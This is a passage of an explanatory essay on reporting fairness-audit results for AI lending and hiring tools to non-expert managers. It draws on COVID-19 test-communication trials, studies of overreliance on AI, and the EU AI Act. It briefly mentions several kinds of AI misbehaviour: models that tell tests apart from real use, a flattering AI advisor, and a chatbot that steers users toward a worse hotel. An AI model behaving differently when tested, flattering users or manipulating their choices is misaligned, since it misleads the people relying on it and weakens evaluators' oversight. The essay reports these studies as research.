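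Not every model with a clean result has a hidden bias. GPT-5.4-mini may be even-handed on average in other settings too, and these studies don't contradict that. But Gao and colleagues tested it with one prompt on entry-level jobs, so an employer using a different prompt has some reason for optimism and still needs to run its own test.

### Repeating the audit, and what it costs

Facchini recommends that organisations use a fixed version of a model where they can, record which version answered each request, and keep the exact prompts. An employer should run a new audit when it receives a retirement notice, when its requests are redirected to another model, or when it rewrites its own prompt or adds a second model. Some scheduled checks are also needed, because GPT-4.1 seems to have changed while its version name stayed the same.

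The number of calls an audit needs depends on the smallest gap that matters. If a model gives different answers in 5.8% of pairs, as GPT-3.5-turbo did, an auditor would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2.1 percentage points, and about 18,000 pairs for a gap of half a point. Testing 1,000 pairs takes 2,000 calls for a single model and 32,000 for a team like those in the triage experiment, which makes 16 calls per decision.

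Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If an employer tests a perfectly fair system every month at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. A stricter threshold lowers that chance but requires more pairs to keep the same detection power. Someone has to investigate each alarm and decide whether to suspend the model during the investigation.

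An organisation can avoid some of this by running an openly available model on its own computers, where no provider can change it. The audit then stays valid as long as the model, the prompt and the kind of applicant stay the same. But the organisation has to pay for the hardware and misses improvements in newer models, including any that reduce bias.

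## Telling the public what a negative COVID-19 test means

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had to explain negative test results to millions of people, much as an auditor has to explain a clean fairness check to a manager. Researchers compared several versions of the explanation in randomised trials, which give direct evidence of how non-experts interpret a negative result and which wordings change that interpretation.

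### What a negative result leaves open

Suppose 1,000 people take a test that detects 70% of infections and never gives a positive result to someone who isn't infected. If 200 of them have the virus, the test finds 140 and misses 60. The 800 uninfected people also test negative, so 60 of the 860 negative results are wrong, or about 7%. If 500 of the 1,000 have the virus, the test misses 150, and 150 of the 650 negative results are wrong, or about 23%. (This is the formula for updating on a clean fairness check, with a detection power of 0.7.)

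After the same negative result, a person who had a 20% chance of infection before the test is much less likely to be infected than a person who had a 50% chance. The laboratory usually doesn't know who has a fever or an infected flatmate, so people have to allow for their own prior risk when they read their results.

### Five ways to explain John's result

In *How do the UK public interpret COVID-19 test results?*, Recchia, Schneider and Freeman (2021) asked 1,744 UK adults about John, a fictional man. A doctor judged from John's symptoms that he had a 50–50 chance of having COVID-19. Half the participants read that his swab test was positive and half that it was negative.

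Some participants got no further information. Others read an explanation from an official UK, US or New Zealand website, with the country's identity removed. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) wrote that a negative result "means the test did not find coronavirus", and didn't mention that the test could miss an infection. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) wrote that people who test negative "probably" weren't infected when they gave the sample. New Zealand's health ministry explained that some infected people test negative, gave reasons such as a badly timed sample, and listed things a negative result can't show. A fifth group read the UK text, to which the researchers had added a similar explanation.

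Everyone then used a slider to estimate the chance that John had the virus when he took the test, and another to indicate whether he should isolate. They also rated how trustworthy the result was. These are the most extreme answers from the 872 people who saw a negative result:

| Explanation | Length in words | Gave John a 0% chance of having had the virus | Completely disagreed that he should isolate |
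|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 443 | 15.2% | 17.4% |
| US | 225 | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| None | 0 | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| UK, expanded | 613 | 7.0% | 8.9% |
| New Zealand | 548 | 4.4% | 3.8% |

Most readers were not falsely reassured. The average estimate was 38%, whereas realistic detection rates imply about 24%. The wording made no significant difference to the average. Many people answered about 50%, which often means "I don't know", but excluding those who also had little confidence in their answer lowered the average only to 37%.

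Overall, only 74 people (8.5%) treated the negative result as certain, but the share was twice as high among those given the official UK text as among those given no text. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02 by the standard test for two proportions). The UK text seems to have made some readers more certain than they would otherwise have been, even though "did not find coronavirus" is as literally accurate as "no counterexample found".

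New Zealand's text had the lowest share of 0% answers. Seven people who read it answered 0%, compared with 15 who were given no explanation, but a gap that small could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the text made readers more cautious, because they were less likely to reject isolation outright (p = 0.02).

The expanded UK text disappointed the researchers because it left about as many people certain as no explanation did, though that was less than half the share for the original UK text. Comparing the two UK texts is the fairest comparison in the trial, because the other official texts also differed in length, layout and advice. But the researchers also reworded the advice on isolating, so the added caveats may not explain the whole difference.

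Recchia and colleagues found these differences in exploratory analyses. Three of the four hypotheses they registered in advance failed, and the fourth held only in part.

### Adding one sentence

A later experiment better isolated the effect of a caveat. In March 2021, 1,200 UK adults imagined that they had no symptoms and had tested negative on a rapid test. They then chose one of four statements about what the result meant. The correct one was that they were most likely not infectious.

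When the message gave only the negative result, 54% of people chose correctly. Adding a second sentence, which told them they were likely not infectious at the time of the test, raised this to 71%. A third, "But there is still a chance you may be infectious", raised it to 89%. Adding a diagram with numbers brought it to 91%, which was not a significant improvement.

Nearly everyone who chose wrongly thought they were definitely not infectious. This was a small error in practice, because the diagram assumed that 1% of people were infected and that the test caught half of them, so someone with a negative result had about a one in 200 chance of being infected. In John's case, the same conclusion would be wrong about one time in four.

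People who understood the remaining risk didn't plan to take more precautions than those who thought there was none. Both groups averaged 6.4 on a seven-point scale. England was in lockdown at the time and almost everyone intended to be careful, so the experiment couldn't show much about whether understanding changes behaviour.

Some laboratories try to convey the caveat through the result's label. *Assessment of the Effective Sensitivity of SARS-CoV-2 Sample Pooling* describes a screening programme that combined samples from several people and reported "not detected" instead of "negative", with a warning that infection was still possible. No trial appears to have compared the two labels with everything else the same. The UK text's "did not find" is close to "not detected", and it didn't prevent false certainty. Avoiding "negative" may still make results less confusing. In *Patient Recommendations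 for the Content and Design of Electronic Returns*, which reports interviews about genetic test results, some patients found the word confusing because it usually refers to something bad.

### Advice for each situation

Another approach is to tell people what to do. In *Assessing How Consumers Interpret and Act on Results*, Woloshin, Dewitt and colleagues (2022) asked 338 US adults to imagine being Jamie, an unvaccinated 45-year-old who takes a home COVID-19 test. Jamie had symptoms, recent contact with an infected person, both or neither. If Jamie had either or both, the CDC advised at the time to quarantine even after a negative result.

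Some participants read the instructions that came with a real test, which the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Others read a version the researchers had redesigned and tried out on potential users, and the rest read no instructions. The redesigned version described the different situations in comparable terms and gave the CDC's advice on quarantine.

| After a negative result | Authorised instructions | Redesigned | None |
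|---|---|---|---|
| Wouldn't quarantine, all three high-risk situations | 33% | 14% | 24% |
| Wouldn't quarantine, symptoms and contact | 36% | 4% | 21% |
| Median estimate of infection, symptoms and contact | 20% | 85% | 60% |
| Would quarantine unnecessarily, no symptoms or contact | 31% | 22% | 10% |

As in the UK trial, people who read an official text made more mistakes than people who read nothing, although here the difference could be due to chance. People who read the redesigned instructions clearly did better than those who read the authorised ones. Some of that improvement probably came from people following direct advice rather than reasoning better about the test.

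Their estimates suggest that the redesign overcorrected. An 85% chance of infection after a negative result is right only if Jamie was about 95% likely to be infected beforehand, assuming the test detects 70% of infections, or about 92% likely if it detects half. Participants' median estimates after a *positive* result in the high-risk situations were only slightly higher, at 87% to 95%. Readers of the redesigned text seem to have treated the negative result as almost worthless. This didn't harm Jamie, who should have quarantined anyway, but it could matter when a decision depends on the test.

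Woloshin and colleagues conclude that their instructions didn't simply make everyone more cautious, since they didn't increase unnecessary quarantine in the low-risk situation. Unnecessary quarantine was indeed no more common than with the authorised text. It was twice as common as with no instructions, but this was six people against three, too few to show whether the instructions made everyone more cautious.

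Participants couldn't tell which instructions were misleading. About four in five rated each version easy to read, and about nine in ten agreed it helped them know what to do after a negative result. Asking readers whether a text is clear is therefore a poor way to find out whether they understand it.

Manufacturers of home tests often don't recommend follow-up after a negative result. *Direct-to-consumer self-tests sold in the UK in 2023* (Davenport, Richter and colleagues, 2025) examined 30 home tests for conditions ranging from low iron to bowel disease. The manufacturers of 27 recommended seeing a health professional after an abnormal result, but only 14 did so after a normal one.

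Even when people receive such advice, they may not remember it. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* describes interviews with people who developed bowel cancer after a negative screening test. They had taken the result as "an all clear", although the screening materials had told them to watch for symptoms. The interviews can't show how common this is, because they included only people whose cancer appeared after a negative test.

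### Whether caveats lower trust

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear losing the public's trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested whether disclosing it reduces trust, with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10% to 34%. Another read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

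On a seven-point scale, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and the vague sentence by 0.26. The vague sentence also lowered trust in the people who produced the number by 0.12 points, but the range had no significant effect on that trust. In a second study, of 2,309 people in the UK, the range had no significant effect on either kind of trust. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the number, but not in the people who produced it.

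Kerr and colleagues recommend giving a range where possible, but readers may not take it in. In the UK study, people who saw a range considered the number no more uncertain than people who saw none. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) had found that a range did make figures such as the number of unemployed people seem less certain. But halving or doubling the range didn't significantly change how uncertain the figures seemed. A manager might similarly notice that a fairness check has a margin of error, but not whether it is 6% or 0.006%.

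Pictures may help readers understand the numbers. *Communicating the Imperfect Diagnostic Accuracy of COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-Tests* (Li, Kalra and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 226 Australian participants, some of whom saw a graphic based on an independent study in which a home test had detected 52% of infections. Those who saw it understood the test's accuracy better. When asked to imagine having symptoms and a negative result after a dinner with infected people, 63% of them said they would stay at home, compared with 49% of those who received no accuracy information. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. The researchers planned for an increase from 76% to 86%, which by the standard formula takes about 240 people per group, and they had about 75.

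Some loss of trust is appropriate when a test is unreliable. Readers of New Zealand's text rated John's result slightly less trustworthy than readers of the UK text did (4.8 versus 5.1 out of 7), and found their text harder to understand. But they also doubted positive results, which were much more reliable. After a positive result, 6.5% of them were certain that John had the virus, compared with 15.4% of people who read no explanation. They still strongly agreed that he should isolate.

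Caveats could also discourage people from taking a test. *The social media response to twice-weekly mass asymptomatic testing in England* quotes people who refused because a negative result could be out of date the next day, though these comments don't show how many people felt that way. In the March 2021 experiment, adding the caveat had no significant effect on people's willingness to take future tests or on how accurate they thought the tests were.

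### How far this applies to fairness checks

A negative COVID-19 test and a fairness check that finds no counterexample could both have missed something. The trials suggest that an accurate message can still leave some readers too certain, and that adding one plain sentence about what the test could have missed helps.

Researchers had measured how often COVID-19 tests detected an infection, in the laboratory and sometimes in people's homes. But most fairness checks have no measured detection rate, so an auditor often can't give a figure for the chance that the check missed something. The auditor could easily say instead that some uncertainty remains, but in experiments by Kerr and colleagues, a vague statement like that lowered trust more than a range did. If the check used random sampling, the auditor can at least use the rule of three to give an upper limit on the failure rate.

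The people in the COVID-19 study also had knowledge that a manager reading a fairness check may lack. By late 2020, the news often covered the accuracy of COVID-19 tests, and most people who read no explanation already knew that a negative result could be wrong. The researchers also told them John's prior chance of infection. A manager may never have heard of a fairness check missing anything, and seldom has an estimate of how likely the system was to be unfair before the check.

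In everyday use, the person reading a COVID-19 result was usually the one at risk and so had a personal reason to be careful, whereas the bank manager isn't the person who gets refused a loan. The trials are a little closer to her position because participants decided for a fictional John or Jamie, though they had no stake in the result.

It also matters what people are allowed to do after a negative result. *Sense and sensitivity*, an ethics paper about inaccurate COVID-19 tests, argues against using negative results from an insensitive test to exempt people from restrictions, because those people are then more likely to spread the virus. The bank's manager similarly dropped a safeguard when she ended the file review.

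## Writing a fairness report for a decision-maker who is not an expert

Suppose the bank replaces its lending tool, and its analysts check the new one far more thoroughly than anyone checked the old one. The manager still receives a single line, "Fairness check passed: no counterexample found."

The analysts know much more than that, and they could report it in fewer than 150 words of ordinary English. They ran 5,000 random pairs of applicants who differed only in sex, and the tool gave both members of every pair the same decision. An exhaustive search like Fairify's ruled out counterexamples in 88% of the input space and ran out of time on the other 12%. They didn't test for unequal treatment by race or disability. To test their check, they planted an unfair rule in each of 20 copies of the tool, and the check detected 14 of them.

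### A first line that describes the search

The report should not use the word "passed", because the analysts never set a standard that the tool could pass or fail. The word also works like the certification label an organisation gives a product after an audit.

Labels can raise trust without being well understood. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, asked 302 Swiss adults how much they would trust an AI with a high-stakes decision, such as a diagnosis or a loan. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 out of 100 once people learned that the AI had a "Digital Trust Label". Everyone rated the unlabelled AI first, so some may have guessed the study's purpose. In separate interviews with 12 people, 11 found that the label's security criterion meant what they had expected, but only two said the same of its fairness criterion. Some of the extra trust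 may therefore have been based on a misunderstanding.

A later experiment found no such rise in trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing a €100,000 inheritance. Some read that their automated adviser was "mathematically verified", some read that a well-known agency had certified it, and some read nothing about its quality. Trust was about 3 out of 5 in all three groups. People invested an average of €56,000 with the verified adviser and €52,000 with the one that had no assurance, a difference that could easily be chance. The clearest effect was that people who read about the verification felt they better understood how the adviser worked. That is a little worrying, because customers can't learn how software picks investments from a proof that it respects their preferences.

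A fairness report is harder to misread if it plainly describes the search: "We compared 5,000 random pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's sex. The tool gave both the same decision every time." Like Alloy's message, this description gives no verdict, but it also includes the size of the search, so the reader can tell a check of 5,000 pairs from a check of 50. No experiment appears to have compared this kind of description with the word "passed" in a fairness report.

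### An upper limit, counted in people

The check found no changed decisions in 5,000 random pairs, so by the rule of three, the rate of changed decisions is below 3/5,000, or 0.06%, with 95% confidence. The bank handles 200,000 applications a year, so up to about 120 applicants a year could be affected. This assumes that the random pairs resemble the bank's real applicants, which the analysts should confirm before reporting the figure.

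Experiments by Kerr and colleagues support giving uncertainty as a number rather than a vague remark, but "0.06%" by itself may mean little to the manager. Converting it into a number of applicants might help, although nobody seems to have tested this with fairness results.

The analysts should not restate the 0.06% limit as "99.94% fair". That sounds like a score for the whole tool, but the limit applies to only one kind of unequal treatment.

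### A separate line for "undecided"

The exhaustive search produced a proof for 88% of the input space and no answer for the rest. The report shouldn't combine these two results as "no counterexample found". At least five of the six networks that Fairify first left undecided turned out to be unfair by Fairify's definition.

The 12% is a share of possible applications, not of real applicants. Let q be the share of real applicants in the undecided region. About 5,000q of the random pairs landed there, all with matching decisions, so up to 3/(5,000q) of the applicants in that region could be affected. As a share of all applicants, that is

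q × 3/(5,000q) = 3/5,000,

the same 0.06% as before. The proof for the other 88% doesn't lower the limit of 120 people, but it shows where they would have to be. If 2% of applicants fall in the undecided region, that is 4,000 people a year, and up to 3% of them could be affected.

A search like Fairify's records which ranges of inputs it left undecided, so the bank can identify applications in those ranges and send some to a human reviewer. The report's writer should explicitly ask for this review, because a manager could take "undecided" as a mildly good sign, as clinicians may have done with the deferral message in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. No study has tested how managers interpret the word.

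### Planting faults to measure the check

The number of pairs shows how extensively the analysts searched, but not how good their check is at finding unfairness. To measure that, they need to run the check on cases they already know are unfair. Software testers have long planted errors in programs to see how many their tests catch, and airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to test the screening staff.

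The bank's analysts made 20 copies of the lending tool and added one unfair rule to each, such as taking ten points off any self-employed woman's score. They ran the whole check on every copy and found the problem in 14, which gives an estimated detection power of 70%. If the manager had initially put the chance that the tool was unfair at 50%, the clean result would reduce her estimate to 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. With only 20 copies, though, the 95% confidence interval for the detection power runs from about 46% to 88%, so her estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

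These figures apply only to faults like the planted ones, and the analysts could make their check look better by planting faults that are easy to find. The 5,000 random pairs alone have a 99% chance of exposing a rule that changes one decision in 1,000, but only a 22% chance if it changes one in 20,000. Someone other than the analysts should choose which rules to plant before the check runs, and base some of them on real complaints.

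The search is complete outside the undecided region, so each of the six rules it missed either affects only applicants inside that region or never uses the sex field. For example, a rule that penalises career breaks would mostly hurt women without using the sex field. As with the district rule, only a comparison of approval rates could reveal it.

Software testers sometimes plant faults to estimate how many real ones exist, dividing the number of real faults found by the share of planted faults found. This fails when the check finds no real faults, because the estimate is zero whether the check caught 70% of the planted faults or 5%. The report should instead give the detection power, which is the share of planted faults the check caught. It should also give the count, "14 of 20 planted faults", because some readers may take "70%" for the chance that the tool is fair. How non-experts understand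 either version is unknown.

### What nobody tested, and when the result expires

If the report doesn't mention race, the manager may assume that the analysts checked it and found nothing. So the report needs to say that they didn't test race, disability or overall approval rates. If the tool used a language model, the report might also need to say that they didn't test it under realistic conditions. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

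A fairness check also doesn't show whether the tool predicts the right thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) discusses an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs instead of medical need. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' need. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%. Someone at the bank similarly has to decide whether the tool should predict missed payments or the bank's profit on each loan, and a comparison of matched pairs can't settle that.

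All this won't fit on one page, but the bank can put it in a model card, a document in which developers record a model's purpose, design, assumptions and performance. Scharowski and colleagues point out that such documents suit practitioners and regulators, but that lay readers probably can't use them to judge a system. The manager therefore also needs the short report, with a link to the card for anyone who wants to check the report.

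The report should name the version tested and also give an expiry date, because Facchini's repeated audits suggest that a model can change while its version name stays the same. The bank runs its own tool, so an expiry date one year away is probably reasonable if the result also lapses as soon as anyone changes the tool.

### What the manager can decide

Most people read a report like this to make a decision, so the last line should connect the result to that decision. Woloshin and colleagues' trial suggests that direct advice helps but can also lead readers to dismiss a negative result altogether, so the bank's report should state what the result supports as well as what it doesn't.

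A general warning would probably be less effective. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who received advice from a flattering AI. Labels that disclosed the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the AI but had little effect on whether its advice influenced them. A warning such as "This check has limitations" could fail in the same way, because a manager can agree with it and still sign the form.

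The timing of a warning may matter too. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example towards a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings. Without a warning, people followed its recommendations 72% of the time. A short warning during the conversation reduced this to 54%. With a briefing beforehand, the rate was about 60%, which was not significantly different from no warning. A manipulative chatbot is quite different from a fairness report, but the result is some reason to state the check's limits next to the manager's signature instead of in a training course.

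The analysts shouldn't decide on their own how much risk the bank will accept. Ideally, the manager sets a limit before the check, such as 200 affected applicants a year, and the report compares the result with it. In this case she hadn't set one, so the analysts can recommend only a cautious next step.

### The finished report

> **Lending tool 4.2: unequal treatment of women and men**
>
> We compared 5,000 random pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's sex, and the tool gave both applications in every pair the same decision. Up to 0.06% of such pairs could still get different decisions, or about 120 of our 200,000 applicants a year. A second search ruled out differences for 88% of possible applications but reached no answer for the other 12%. To test the check, we planted 20 unfair rules. It caught 14 and may do worse on other kinds. We did not test for race, disability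 or overall approval rates. These results are valid for version 4.2 until 1 December 2027, or until anyone changes the tool. They support a limited trial with monthly file reviews that include undecided cases. We recommend checking race and disability before a full launch, and not calling the tool fair.

Nobody has tested this format on managers. Indirect evidence, mostly from medical tests, supports stating the remaining risk and giving advice about the decision. Nobody has directly tested the planted-fault figure, the list of untested groups, the expiry date or the separate line for undecided cases. The report includes them on the reasonable argument that a manager without them would have to guess.

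### Leaving out the explanation

A paragraph explaining why the result makes sense could make the manager less careful, even if everything in it is true. Many analysts would want to add one, and they might write that the tool doesn't use sex as an input and that its developers followed good practice.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them answers from an AI. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. This is how often people agreed with the AI:

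| The AI's answer came with | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more often with wrong answers partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less inclined to ask follow-up questions. People rated their likelihood of asking one at 65% when the AI gave only a wrong answer, but at 28% when it added an explanation. The new report is mainly supposed to solve the problem of managers not asking questions.

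Sources were the only addition that both raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. So the online version of the bank's report should link each number to the log behind it and leave out the reassuring paragraph. But Kim and colleagues' participants clicked on the links only about a quarter of the time. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. The bank would be wise to assign someone to open the logs.

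Pictures can also mislead. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that people reading medical images generally became less accurate when they saw an AI's heatmap, and improved again when they saw its diagnosis and confidence. A coloured fairness dashboard might mislead decision-makers in a similar way, but that is a guess.

### Asking the manager to think first

Another way to prevent overtrust is to show the manager the result only after she has formed her own view. She may then be less inclined to accept the report's conclusion.

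In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it. When the AI named the wrong ingredient, 64% of answers followed it if people saw the suggestion immediately, compared with 48% if they had to take one of these steps first.

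When the AI was wrong, people using the slower designs still did worse than people with no AI. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% without AI and 8% with the ordinary designs. Accuracy over all the questions didn't improve. The main comparison combines the three slower designs, and the differences between them weren't significant, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

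Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, more directly tested the effect of answering first. In one experiment, 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one arrangement, they saw the AI's answer immediately. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

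Overall accuracy was about the same in both arrangements. People accepted wrong advice less often when it appeared after they had answered. But in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the person had independently made the same mistake. Because the two answers agreed, the system displayed nothing and the mistake was not corrected. As a result, people did worse on the AI's errors when they answered first than when they saw its advice from the start.

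A fairness report is likely to have the same problem. If the manager writes down "I expect the tool is fair" and then reads that the check found nothing, she has no reason to look again. It might be better for her to write questions instead of a verdict. Before opening the report, she could list the groups she is most worried about and how many affected applicants she would tolerate. If she lists disabled applicants, the entry "Not tested: disability" answers a question she has already asked. This adaptation is plausible, but nobody has tried it in an experiment.

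Making people write something doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* also tested a version of its warning that required a written reply, and people in that group followed the chatbot 63% of the time. That rate was not significantly different from the rate with the simple warning or with no warning. However, each group had only about 30 people, too few to reliably detect a moderate difference.

### Toolkits and templates

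An analyst often starts with a fairness toolkit, a software package that calculates measures such as impact ratios and suggests ways to improve them. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) reports on a survey of practitioners and on sessions in which people in industry thought aloud while using toolkits. Practitioners needed more help putting fairness problems in context and discussing them with nontechnical colleagues. An analyst can have correct measures from a toolkit and still not know how to explain them to a manager.

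The format above could help with that sentence, but people can fill in any template without thinking. In Liu and Gao's small test, a checklist seemed to make a language model less careful. An analyst who has completed seven lines of a form may likewise feel that the work is done, even if the planted faults were trivial. There is little evidence on how often this happens with fairness toolkits.

One defence is to have a second person compare each line with the logs before the report goes out. Liu and Gao had some success with the equivalent for language models. That person could start with the line on untested groups, which is the easiest to leave incomplete.

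### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

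The Act lists credit scoring and hiring as high-risk uses. The duties for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that governments should use the delay to improve how organisations assess these systems.

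Article 14 would help the bank's loan officers more than the manager who decides whether the bank will use the lending tool. It covers people who oversee the tool, as the officers would. The manager is reading a report about the tool from a separate checker, and that checker is probably not a high-risk system itself.

Awareness is also a modest goal, because it doesn't reliably prevent overreliance, and people can sometimes resist overreliance without becoming more aware. In Skitka's second experiment, teaching students about omission errors didn't reduce those errors. In *AI Watchdog*, the simple warning changed people's choices, although they were no better at identifying the manipulation afterwards. A bank could also test its staff's oversight by planting a few wrongly refused applications in the monthly file review and counting how many the reviewers catch.

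### Unread caveats and untested tools

Some critics will say that managers don't read caveats, and that a longer report only gives the bank a better excuse when something goes wrong. They are partly right. In the COVID-19 trials, a long official text prevented false certainty no better than having no text at all, while one added sentence clearly helped. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found the same tension in the interviews about AI labels in *Bridging the Communication Gap*. The labels have to be simple enough to use but detailed enough to be informative.

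The report should be short, with the most important lines where people will see them. A manager who reads only the first and last paragraphs of the bank's report learns what the analysts compared, that two groups still need checking, and that she shouldn't call the tool fair. If the bank needed to cut further, it could move the 12% to the model card, as long as the report kept the instruction to review undecided cases. A simple way to test the report is to ask a few managers what they would approve after reading it. Asking whether they found it clear would reveal little, as Woloshin and colleagues' trial showed.

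The objection that strict wording may discourage testing is harder to answer. A bank that runs this check creates a document listing 120 applicants as possibly affected, which a lawyer for one of them might obtain. The bank can avoid creating that document by not running the check. Caveats didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to take future COVID-19 tests, but those people, unlike a bank, weren't worried about being sued.

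The new format at least gives the bank a reason to test more. With 50,000 pairs instead of 5,000, the bank could report a limit of 12 applicants a year instead of 120. A report that said only "passed" would read the same after either test, or after a test of 50 pairs, so the bank would have no reason to pay for the larger one. But this matters only to a bank that has already decided to test, and where testing is voluntary, some companies will probably prefer not to know. Regulators could reduce that temptation by requiring the same short report from every lender. A lender that had run no check would then have to write "Not tested" on every line.
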